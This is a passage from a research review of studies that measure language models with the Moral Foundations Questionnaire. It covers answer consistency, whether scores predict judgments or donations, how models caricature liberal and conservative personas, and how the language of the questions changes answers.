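GPT-4 was roughly as consistent as people on both the MFQ and the vignettes. Claude was slightly more consistent than people on the vignettes but much less consistent on the MFQ.

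Nunes and colleagues then used the five MFQ scores to predict the average rating for each of seven types of vignette, with physical and emotional harm counted separately. R-squared ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 for GPT-4 and from 0.04 to 0.10 for Claude. In samples of this size, five predictors unrelated to the ratings would produce an R-squared of about 0.03 on average. GPT-4's average was 0.036, barely above that level, and Claude's was 0.068, which is still small.

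Six of the seven types have a matching MFQ score (liberty has none), which gives 12 pairs to test across the two models. Only loyalty for GPT-4 and sanctity for Claude were statistically significant at the 5% level. The sanctity result is doubtful because Claude's sanctity score predicted harsher ratings of the other six types as well, which looks more like a tendency to give high numbers than a concern for sanctity.

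### The charge of hypocrisy

Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are moral hypocrites, meaning that the values they endorse in the abstract conflict with their judgments of concrete cases involving those values. Their example is Alex, who says that unfair treatment matters a great deal to right and wrong but rates copying in an exam and cheating in a marathon as not at all wrong. They acknowledge that the definition is partly their own choice, and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for what a model does. They suggest that models may have learned which answers go together within each instrument without learning the concept that connects the two instruments. Later papers have repeated the finding, including *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which describes it as a gap between principles and judgments.

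But the regressions don't test this definition. Suppose a model gives every fairness item a 5 and rates all cheating as extremely wrong in every run. It isn't hypocritical, but its fairness score can't predict its ratings because neither changes. A second model that gives every fairness item a 5 but always rates cheating as harmless would be as hypocritical as Alex, and the regression couldn't distinguish it from the first.

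Detecting hypocrisy in this sense requires comparing the levels of the answers. The evidence on levels is rough because it comes from different models and years, but it suggests consistency rather than hypocrisy. Assistants mostly rate care and fairness highest on the MFQ, and Kirgis's models were likewise stricter than Americans about those two foundations and more lenient about the binding ones.

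### Why runs are the wrong thing to correlate

Runs of GPT-4 differ only in question order and random sampling, at a temperature of 1.2 (0.85 for Claude). A difference in loyalty scores between two runs therefore doesn't reflect a difference in the model, whereas people with different loyalty scores differ in upbringing, politics and much else.

High alphas, such as 0.81, probably arise because the model can see its earlier answers. If each answer varied at random and independently of the others, alpha would be close to zero. But a few high numbers at the start make further high numbers more probable, so the items would correlate even though nothing lasting distinguishes one run from another. GPT-4's MFQ alphas were higher when the MFQ came first, so the earlier text did affect them.

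On this reading, Nunes and colleagues tested whether small differences in a model's first set of answers carry over to the second set in the same conversation, and found that they mostly don't. This result is useful, but much narrower than a finding of hypocrisy.

The published tables also suggest that a lack of variation in the ratings was part of the problem. For the same predictor, the standard errors for GPT-4's loyalty ratings are nearly four times those for its physical-harm ratings. Nunes and colleagues describe all their variables as standardized, but if they were, these standard errors would be almost equal. The ratings were probably still in their original units, which would mean that GPT-4's judgments of disloyalty varied nearly four times as much from run to run as its judgments of physical harm. Loyalty was the only foundation whose score predicted GPT-4's matching ratings, and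 physical harm had the lowest R-squared, at 0.008.

A small invented example shows what correlating runs can miss. Three models take both instruments four times each.

| Model | Loyalty score in runs 1 to 4 | Rating of disloyal acts in runs 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 1.4, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.1, 1.3 |
| B | 2.4, 2.4, 2.6, 2.6 | 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1 |
| C | 3.4, 3.4, 3.6, 3.6 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.7, 2.9 |

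The correlation is zero within each model, but the models' average loyalty scores (1.5, 2.5 and 3.5) perfectly predict the average severity of their ratings (1.2, 2.0 and 2.8). The same would be true if A, B and C were three personas played by one model.

Correlations across models can mislead, because a model that favours high numbers will score high on both instruments whatever it is rating, and models from the same company are not independent cases. Still, this is the comparison that corresponds to correlating scores across people.

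### Tests across models

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* comes closest to making this comparison for the MFQ. It treats each of 17 models as one individual and compares the model's MFQ scores with the advice the model gives on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the relevant foundation. For example, advice not to stand up to an authority figure counted as high on authority.

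The models' MFQ scores didn't match the advice they gave. Questionnaires on sexism and racism did even worse, because models with higher scores tended to show less of the corresponding bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods. However, scores on the different questionnaires did correlate with one another across models roughly as theory predicts.

The study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one found in people. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant, and eight of the models belong to two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Advice is also harder to predict from questionnaire scores than a wrongness rating is. Whatever its authority score, a model might recommend keeping quiet in front of a manager because the user could lose their job by speaking up.

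A larger study that doesn't use the MFQ makes the negative result more credible. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing borderline requests, so a mismatch between answers and behavior can't be explained by the questions having been designed for people. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The final scales were internally consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93, but the average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09.

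Unreliable raters can't explain most of this gap. Contreras estimates that the ratings were reliable enough for correlations to reach 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about how cautious the models were, but their ratings of caution had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Only wordiness showed a noticeable correlation, 0.40, and that estimate is uncertain because it comes from just 25 models.

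Sometimes models' judgments differ too little for questionnaire scores to predict the differences. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. Each option expressed a different value, such as security or achievement. The models' overall preferences were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair.

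Huang and colleagues also compared the values that models chose most often with those they rated highest on a questionnaire. The correlation across the ten values was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people in the study. People therefore also show a gap between their stated values and their choices, and with only ten values, a difference this small doesn't establish that the gap is larger in models.

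*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares two rankings of values for each of eight open-weight models, one from a questionnaire and one from the probabilities the model assigns to various replies to real user queries. Rankings from two versions of the questionnaire agreed with each other at 0.74 on average, but with the reply-based ranking at only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the same replies they would identify with.

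Moral judgments may also be too unstable to predict. Wasson and colleagues forced models to choose between vignettes and checked whether the choices were transitive. If a model treats betrayal as worse than disobedience, and disobedience as worse than cheating, it should treat betrayal as worse than cheating. Otherwise no ranking of the violations can describe its choices. In 36 of 60 sets, the models' more probable choices fitted a single ranking. When each of those choices also had to have a probability of at least 90%, only eight sets did, six of them from GPT-5.2.

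Wasson and colleagues point out that averaging over all the sets hid this. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. An MFQ score might therefore correlate with a model's average judgment but do little to predict its choice between two particular wrongs. GPT-5.2's greater consistency suggests that such predictions could improve with better models.

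None of these studies correlates MFQ scores with vignette ratings across models. That test should be feasible, at least for loyalty, because models differ widely both in the MFQ scores that Costa and colleagues collected and in Kirgis's vignette ratings.

### A test across personas

Giving a model different personas can produce the variation in answers that repeated runs lack. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model play 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They used software that scores moral language to estimate each executive's moral foundations from speeches, interviews and annual reports, then put the scores in the prompt. Each simulated executive completed the MFQ and judged six sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several.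 The researchers compared the results with those from an earlier study of 307 people.

In a pilot with 25 executives, the scores in the persona prompts correlated with the resulting MFQ scores at 0.60 or more for every foundation except authority, where the correlation was 0.18. But the scores explained little of the variation in the model's judgments on the dilemmas. R-squared was between 0.003 and 0.015 across five repetitions when the model could draw on all five scores, and between 0.017 and 0.051 when the instructions told it to rely on one foundation at a time. With 181 personas, chance alone would give an R-squared of about 0.03.

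The details of these results don't support Garzon-Vico and colleagues' interpretation of them as a muted version of the human pattern. In people, higher care and sanctity scores both predicted less willingness to sacrifice someone, with standardized coefficients of about −0.25. For the simulated executives, the care and sanctity coefficients were near zero or changed sign between repetitions. Higher authority scores predicted more willingness in all five repetitions under one set of instructions, and less willingness in four of five under the other.

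This is better evidence than the correlations across runs, because the personas' questionnaire answers did differ. But it covers only one model and one kind of dilemma. The personas may also have answered the MFQ by restating the scores in their prompts. The prompts gave no such direct guidance on whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several.

### Prompts and donations

Abdulhai and colleagues checked whether prompts that change a model's MFQ scores also change its behaviour. For each foundation, they searched for the sentence that most raised GPT-3 DaVinci2's score, then put that sentence before a dialogue in which someone asks for a donation to Save the Children. If the model agreed to give, it chose among five amounts from $10 to $250. They ran each prompt 20 times and used the model's probabilities for the five amounts to calculate an average donation.

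| Aim of the prompt | Wording | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise loyalty | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | $144.87 |
| Raise sanctity | You believe that some people are more important than others. | $112.45 |
| Raise fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | $108.07 |
| Raise authority | You believe in traditional roles. | $97.71 |
| Liberal identity | You are politically liberal. | $95.86 |
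| None | No added sentence | $92.66 |
| Raise care | You do not like to cause harm. | $88.09 |
| Moderate identity | You are politically moderate. | $79.36 |
| Conservative identity | You are politically conservative. | $23.93 |

Abdulhai and colleagues show that a prompt can change both a model's MFQ scores and its behaviour on another task. They infer that the two go together, so that a consistent bias in the scores may indicate a bias elsewhere. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the prompt could affect each separately. A prompt describing someone who would sacrifice themselves for their country raises the loyalty score because the loyalty items are about country and group. A model playing that character might well also give more, because such a person sounds generous.

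The care prompt produced slightly smaller donations than no prompt. If the scores predicted giving, care should be the best predictor, because the money goes to children in need. The prompts for loyalty and authority, which conservatives rate higher than liberals do, raised donations, but the conservative prompt cut them by three quarters. Abdulhai and colleagues call these results somewhat contradictory and note evidence that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals do.

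The low conservative average comes mostly from the seven out of ten runs in which the model refused to donate. If those runs were counted as $0, the rest averaged about $80, almost the same as under the moderate prompt. A stereotype of the stingy conservative seems to have appeared in some runs but not in others.

A better version would use many differently worded prompts for each foundation and check whether the prompts that raise the loyalty score most also raise donations most. The prompts would have to leave out sentences about sacrifice, since these suggest generosity by themselves.

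### Moral priming and political answers

Newer studies have used the same approach with political tests. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and several small open-weight models. They gave each model a set of MFQ answers that either agreed or disagreed with the items for one foundation, and told it that these answers expressed its own moral outlook. The model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

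The table shows how far the average position moved between rejecting and endorsing each foundation. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarianism. In the "voter" version, the model played a strategist choosing the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with that moral outlook.

| Foundation | Economic, own opinion | Social, own opinion | Economic, voter | Social, voter |
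|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.91 | 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 3.64 | 9.28 |
| Sanctity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 1.15 | 7.09 |

As in the American pattern, the individualizing foundations moved the models to the left and the binding foundations moved them mainly towards authoritarianism. These shifts are large, but the contrast is extreme. Hardly anyone rejects care altogether, and much of the difference may come from models told to do so. Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people but compared them with the models only on two ethical theories, utilitarianism and deontology, so it is unclear how much the models exaggerate the effect of each foundation.

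Some of the shift comes from overlap between the two tests. The MFQ has an item on pride in one's country's history, and the Political Compass asks whether it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. A model that has just endorsed the first item can reject the second without having a general concern for loyalty.

The shifts were also larger when the model was appealing to a voter than when it gave its own opinion. This suggests that models have learned which political opinions tend to go with which moral concerns, and that they apply these associations more strongly to other people than to themselves. The associations are useful for simulating voters, but they don't mean that a model's default MFQ scores would predict its default politics.

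*Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, used a more natural setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large filled in StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting-advice test with 30 statements, on behalf of invented voters. The voters' descriptions conveyed their values indirectly and covered all 31 combinations of the five foundations, plus a neutral profile. The prompts named no parties. The answers varied enough to overlap with several groups of Dutch parties, so the models didn't give every voter the same left-leaning advice.

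The effect of such priming on ordinary conversation is less certain. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also tests personas defined by demographic traits. These personas shifted the models' questionnaire scores in the directions seen in people, but did not shift the probabilities of different replies to everyday queries in the same way. The political tests are also questionnaires, so a model told to value authority might choose authoritarian answers on them and still give a user much the same advice about a difficult boss.

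## Can models answer as a liberal or a conservative would?

Asking a model to answer as a liberal or a conservative usually shifts its answers in the expected direction, but the answers come closer to those of real liberals than to those of real conservatives. In several cases, asking a model to answer as a conservative moved its answers further from those of real conservatives.

### The vocabulary of each side

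*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) looked for political differences in the arguments that models write. The study used 3,000 short scenarios about people's conduct. Each model argued both that the act was moral and that it was immoral, once as a liberal and once as a conservative, which made four arguments per scenario and 12,000 per model. The four models were Meta's OPT-30B and three of OpenAI's DaVinci engines.

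Simmons then counted the words that three published dictionaries associate with each foundation and calculated each foundation's share of the total. For example, if care accounts for 30% of the moral vocabulary in a model's liberal arguments and 22% in its conservative ones, the effect of the label on care is 8 percentage points.

Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 such effects. All but 11 went in the direction the theory predicts, with more care and fairness words in the liberal arguments and more loyalty, authority and sanctity words in the conservative ones. The 11 exceptions were all smaller than one point. Newer models followed the same pattern in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B stressed the binding foundations when judging moral dilemmas as conservatives, and care and fairness when judging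 them as liberals.

Word counts show which subjects come up in an argument, but not the position taken on them. Simmons merged the positive and negative words for each foundation, so an argument that tradition doesn't matter could score much like an argument that it does. The study also didn't compare these political differences with those between real liberals and conservatives writing about the same scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether the models exaggerate them.

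### One-word labels on the questionnaire

Abdulhai and colleagues could check for exaggeration because they used the MFQ, for which human averages exist. They gave GPT-3 DaVinci2 a sentence such as "You are politically conservative." before the questions. Each table cell gives the model's summed distance from liberals, moderates and conservatives, in that order.

| Label | Project Implicit | American students | Korean students |
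|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 1.48 / 1.23 | 4.83 / 2.98 / 2.57 | 3.53 / 2.88 / 2.57 |
| Liberal | 2.53 / 1.92 / 2.64 | 2.60 / 2.42 / 4.07 | 1.63 / 2.12 / 2.67 |
| Moderate | 3.37 / 1.48 / 1.77 | 4.33 / 1.88 / 2.23 | 2.53 / 1.58 / 1.03 |
| Conservative | 6.03 / 3.48 / 2.44 | 6.67 / 4.22 / 2.90 | 4.87 / 3.92 / 2.97 |

The liberal label moved GPT-3's answers 1.5 to 2.2 points closer to those of liberals in all three samples. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 can answer as a liberal or a moderate on request, which slightly overstates their results. With the liberal label, its answers were closest to those of liberals only in the Korean sample, and were slightly closer to those of moderates in the other two. With the moderate label, its answers were closest to those of moderates in two samples and to those of conservatives in the Korean one.

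The conservative label made GPT-3's answers less like those of conservatives in every sample, and doubled their distance from those of conservatives in the Project Implicit sample. It moved the answers away from those of liberals, as it should have, but also away from everyone else's. Part of the problem was that the model rated fairness low when labelled conservative, while real conservatives rate it highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

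Comparing it with the default answers makes this failure look worse than it was. DaVinci2's default profile was probably close to the conservatives' because it was fairly flat, so it had little room to get closer. The other four models in the study didn't adapt to the labels the way DaVinci2 did.

Münker (2024), in *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment*, repeated the test on seven open-weight models. Each model answered the MFQ 50 times without a persona and 50 times each as someone "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative, for a total of 1,400 questionnaires. The table gives distances from the Project Implicit averages. Münker describes these distances as sums, but they are so small that they must be averages per foundation. Multiplying them by five makes them comparable with the GPT-3 figures.

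| Model | Default, from liberals | Liberal persona, from liberals | Default, from conservatives | Conservative persona, from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
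| Qwen 72B | 1.62 | 0.41 | 1.37 | 1.20 |

The liberal persona brought the answers of six of the seven models closer to those of liberals, while the conservative persona moved five models' answers further from those of conservatives. Münker also compared the models with the American and Korean student samples. Across all three samples, the liberal persona brought answers closer to those of liberals in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the conservative persona moved them further from those of conservatives in 12 of 21. Gemma is a clear exception, since its answers with the conservative persona differed from those of the Project Implicit conservatives by only 0.18 points per foundation.

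Llama 3's answers as a conservative were 0.63 points further from each of the nine human groups, liberal and conservative alike, than its default answers were. This is probably because Llama 3 already scored above every group on every foundation, and the persona raised its average score further. The failure doesn't look like the caricature that Abdulhai and colleagues describe, because the model endorsed more of everything, whereas a caricatured conservative would presumably care less about fairness.

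### Do simulated conservatives differ from one another?

Real conservatives disagree with each other, so a good simulation should match their spread as well as their average. Münker at first treats low variance between the 50 answer sheets as a good sign, because it means a persona behaves reliably. But he adds that a stand-in for people should perhaps be as uncertain as people are. The study has no human variance figures to compare with the models'.

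Most of the simulated groups were much more uniform than real ones, based on a rough comparison with the Project Implicit data. The variance of the models' answers to a single item averaged 0.24, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. Among American liberals, and among conservatives, the standard deviation of a foundation score is between 0.7 and 1.1 points, and single answers vary more than scores averaged over several items. Mixtral 8x7B's 50 simulated conservatives gave nearly identical answers, with a variance of 0.04. Qwen's moderates were the most varied group, with a variance of 1.12.

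The 50 answer sheets are unsurprisingly uniform, because they all came from the same one-line description. More varied descriptions should produce more varied answers, which is one reason to give models detailed characters to play.

### Characters built from polling data

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested their four models with both labels and characters. In the label condition, the models answered "from the perspective of someone with" a liberal or conservative ideology, without "centering or emphasizing this theme". In the character condition, they played 28 invented people, 14 liberal and 14 conservative.

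The researchers took the characters' traits from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They chose traits that were common among liberals or conservatives and strongly associated with belonging to that group. Each character has four to nine of these traits. Sarah Kim, for example, is a 35-year-old urban planner in Seattle, an atheist and environmental activist who has just been promoted. John Davidson is 61 and owns a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa. He is a Protestant, values hard work and family, and started work straight after high school.

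The table shows how far the models' averages were above or below those of human liberals and conservatives. (The paper's own table prints some signs inconsistently, so the signs here follow from its comparisons between prompts.)

| Foundation | Liberal label | Liberal characters | Conservative label | Conservative characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
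| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Sanctity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

With the liberal label, the models scored within 0.3 points of human liberals on every foundation, and the differences on fairness and sanctity weren't statistically significant. With the conservative label, they scored higher than human conservatives on all five. The conservative characters came closer than the label did on care and fairness, but scored far too high on the binding foundations. They were 2.30 standard deviations above human conservatives on sanctity and 2.64 on authority, although the authority gap is so large partly because the models' answers on that foundation hardly varied.

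The label failed because it barely changed the models' default answers, which were already too high on every foundation. The characters changed the answers too much. Their average authority score works out at about 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for human conservatives.

The exaggeration is easier to see in the gap between the two sides. Positive numbers in the next table mean that liberals score higher.

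| Foundation | People | Labels | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | −0.29 | −0.89 | −1.58 |
| Authority | −0.82 | −1.55 | −2.74 |
| Sanctity | −1.04 | −1.50 | −2.57 |

When playing liberals and conservatives, the models exaggerated the political divide on the binding foundations and understated it on care and fairness. Some of the exaggeration may come from the form of the questions. The models only rated their agreement with statements, while the human averages appear to combine agreement and relevance ratings. People's political gaps are wider on agreement ratings alone (1.19 for authority and 1.41 for sanctity), but the gaps between the models' liberal and conservative characters are still about twice as wide as those.

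### What the characters can show

The results for the characters show that a short biography can change a model's moral scores more than a political label does. The biographies name no party or ideology, but the full prompts may have. The paper presents the characters as a way to study less explicit leanings, yet it also describes the condition as a persona combined with a political identity.

The design can't show which traits had the effect, as Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge, because the characters' traits vary together. Twelve of the 14 conservatives are Christian or have some tie to a church, and none of the 14 liberals is religious. Thirteen of the conservatives are 46 or older, and 12 of the liberals are 35 or younger. The sanctity scores would look much the same if the models had answered the chastity item according to religion alone.

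I also doubt that the average conservative is the right comparison. The conservative characters have an average age of about 52, and most are rural, religious and without a degree. The Project Implicit volunteers in the human baseline had a median age of 32. A real 61-year-old Protestant shopkeeper in Iowa may well score above the average conservative volunteer on sanctity, and a model that reflects this would be correct. To measure stereotyping, researchers would need the answers of real people with the same traits as each character.

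It also isn't always obvious whether someone should be classed as a liberal or a conservative. Maria Elena Torres, a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico with mounting bills, is an example of a liberal in the body of the paper and a conservative in its appendix. Real people with her traits include plenty of liberals and plenty of conservatives.

Still, the characters' unrepresentative traits can't fully explain the models' answers. Those answers were nearly uniform, although real people with similar backgrounds disagree about obedience and respect for rank. The models' answers also didn't match those of human conservatives when the models were given only the label, without a biography that made the character unusual.

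### How far personas move different models

Costa and colleagues measured how much personas of any kind change a model's answers. They gave the same 100 character descriptions, from a large existing collection, to the 15 assistants whose default answers they had collected. Each assistant answered the questionnaire ten times as each character, which took 30,000 requests per assistant.

They measure moral susceptibility by how much a model's answers differ between personas. For each item, they average the model's answers for each persona and calculate the standard deviation of those averages. If three personas average 1, 3 and 5 on an item, the standard deviation for that item is 1.63. Susceptibility, *S*, is the mean of these standard deviations over the 30 items. A model whose average answers were the same for every persona would have an *S* of 0.

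Moral robustness is how steady the answers are when the same persona gets the same item again. Costa and colleagues take the standard deviation of the repeated answers, average it over all personas and items, and divide 1 by the result:

*R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

The table gives the range for each family of models.

| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
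|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

On average, the Llama models' answers changed least between personas and the Gemini models' changed most. Among individual models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout were nearly tied for the smallest change. The Claude models gave by far the most repeatable answers, but their answers changed between personas about as much as those of most other models. Repeatability and the amount of change were unrelated across the 15 models, with a correlation of −0.03, so a model can play a role very consistently and still answer very differently from its default.

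The robustness figures make the models look more different than they are, because dividing by a very small number gives a very large one. Repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 points for DeepSeek V3. Both are small on a scale from 0 to 5, as expected at the low sampling temperature of 0.1.

The scores for separate foundations suggest that the exaggeration Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found isn't limited to political roles. Averaged over all 15 models, susceptibility was about 0.6 for care and fairness items and about 0.9 for the binding ones. With one persona, the models averaged 4.58 on authority and 4.40 on sanctity, almost the same as with the conservative characters. People also vary somewhat more on the binding foundations, so some of the difference in susceptibility is realistic. But susceptibility measures only how much the answers move,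 and Costa and colleagues didn't compare the personas with people, so a high score could mean either that a model is good at playing different characters or that it exaggerates them.

### How people misjudge their opponents

People exaggerate political differences too. In their 2012 study of moral stereotypes, Graham and colleagues had Americans fill in the MFQ either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants across the political spectrum got the direction of the differences right but overstated their size.

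The models in the study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but they understated it on care and fairness. So they weren't simply repeating the human stereotype. GPT-3's answers as a conservative, with their low fairness score, fit that stereotype better.

The two parties can also differ in how accurately they judge each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly shopping and guessed how a typical opponent would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans were off by only 0.24 about Democrats. The chatbots that played a typical member of each party were more extreme than the people they represented, but the Republican bot was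 still far closer to Republicans' answers than Democrats' guesses were. The questions covered a single subject and no moral foundations, but the result suggests that it would be fairer to compare political personas with people's guesses about their opponents as well as with the opponents' real answers. Researchers who want to know what conservatives think should still ask them, though a model's answer could be more accurate than a liberal colleague's guess.

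### Caricature, post-training or the role itself?

Training text contains the associations that these roles draw on. OPT-30B had no post-training, and its liberal and conservative arguments still differed in the expected ways. If much of the text about conservatives exaggerates their views, a model would learn the exaggeration too. But the text must also contain accurate information. *CoMPosT* (2023), a paper on detecting caricature in simulated people, cites earlier work in which simulated Republican and Democratic Twitter users gave opinions of politicians and social groups that corresponded to those in an American election survey.

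Münker suspects post-training instead, and argues that developers' safeguards limit how well a model can play someone on the right. This could explain why care stayed at its usual high level under the conservative label in the study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, though fairness fell by about a third of a point. Characters who score 4.6 on authority are hard to explain this way, since safeguards against right-wing views should have kept that score down.

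Costa and colleagues attribute susceptibility mainly to pretraining, because susceptibility didn't differ significantly between model families, whereas family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). I find this argument weak. Family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and with only 15 models a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Similar post-training could also make the families similarly susceptible, since developers commonly train their assistants to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role.

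The best direct evidence on the effect of the role description comes from *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which turned the answers of real participants in a 2020 American election survey into personas, then removed the political statements step by step. With the full description, GPT-4o mini overstated the personas' preference for their own party over the other by about 15 points on a 0–100 scale. Removing the list of people and groups that the persona "loves" or "hates" brought this preference down to the real participants' level. Every persona also called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean until its party identity was removed as well. Three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave similar results.

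Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records what someone thinks of a party but not how often they think about it, and a prompt turns that opinion into an instruction that applies to everything the model does. This would also explain the answers given for the characters in the Pew-based study. John Davidson probably spends most of his day thinking about his shop, but a model given only a short paragraph about him may base every answer about chastity or obedience on his faith. Salience explains less well why bare labels left the same models' conservative answers almost unchanged.

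Salience also doesn't explain why models are less accurate when they answer as conservatives. In the election-survey experiment, left and right personas with full descriptions were about equally partisan. However, Michailidis and colleagues cite other work in which models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

Part of the asymmetry on the MFQ may have a simpler cause. The models that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested started out with scores that were too high on all five foundations. To match human liberals, they mainly had to agree less with statements about loyalty, authority and sanctity, as the word "liberal" suggests. To match human conservatives, they had to lower all five scores by between 0.5 and 1.0 points. That meant agreeing less that children should respect authority or that chastity is a virtue, which the word "conservative" does not suggest.

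## Does the language of the questions change the answers?

Changing the language of the questions does change a model's answers, but it rarely brings them much closer to those of people who speak that language. Translating the questionnaire gives the model a clue about who might be answering without assigning it a persona. Given the questions in Arabic, a model might answer as Arabic speakers do, as it does in English, or in a way that matches neither.

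Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o mini answers moral questions differently in different languages. They asked it questions from two international surveys about whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce and suicide can be justified, using the languages each country's respondents had used. The answers varied a lot between languages, so the model wasn't just translating one fixed set of opinions. But related languages didn't reliably produce similar answers, and the answers matched the population's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On abortion, divorce and casual sex, the answers clustered around values typical of Western countries whatever the language.

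Language is also only a rough guide to a population. The MFQ-2 samples include people from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all Arabic-speaking countries. A model given only Arabic text can't match all three samples if their averages differ.

### Poison, presents and negation

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, gave the MFQ in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German to language models. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model, and one single-language model for each language. These older models turn a sentence into a list of numbers and don't write replies, so they couldn't choose an answer from a scale.

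The researchers therefore got scores another way. They put verbs into template questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction in which the resulting lists of numbers differed most. That direction separated good acts from bad ones, and a sentence's position along it gave its score, mostly between −1 (bad) and 1 (good). The method worked well for simple acts, with scores that correlated with people's ratings at between 0.74 and 0.86 in every language.

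Slightly longer phrases caused trouble, as these scores for film subtitles show.

| Subtitle | German-only model | XLM-R in German | XLM-R in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. (Pure poison.) | −0.61 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! (I'll strangle you!) | −0.41 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| Verräter wie Sie! (Traitors like you!) | −0.56 | −0.39 | 0.72 |

XLM-R probably processed "Gift", the German word for poison, as the English word "gift", and in English it seems to have treated "like you" as a compliment. These scores clearly don't reflect German or American views of poison and treason, but on a moral questionnaire the same kind of error could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference.

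The MFQ items were harder still. Hämmerl and colleagues started from the published translations but shortened the relevance items into simple statements and removed negations such as "not" and "never", reversing the scores to compensate. They also reworded other items that the models had scored with an unexpected sign. These changes make the models' profiles look more coherent than they would have otherwise, and they mean that models and people answered slightly different questions.

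None of the profiles matched the average pattern of the German, Czech, American or Chinese samples. XLM-R's profiles in five languages were somewhat more similar to each other than those of the five single-language models, which is weak evidence that training one model on many languages makes its answers more similar across languages. Among the Germans, Czechs and Americans, differences between individuals or political camps seemed larger than differences between countries, so the human samples offered few national differences for a model to reproduce.

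### Four chat models in eight languages

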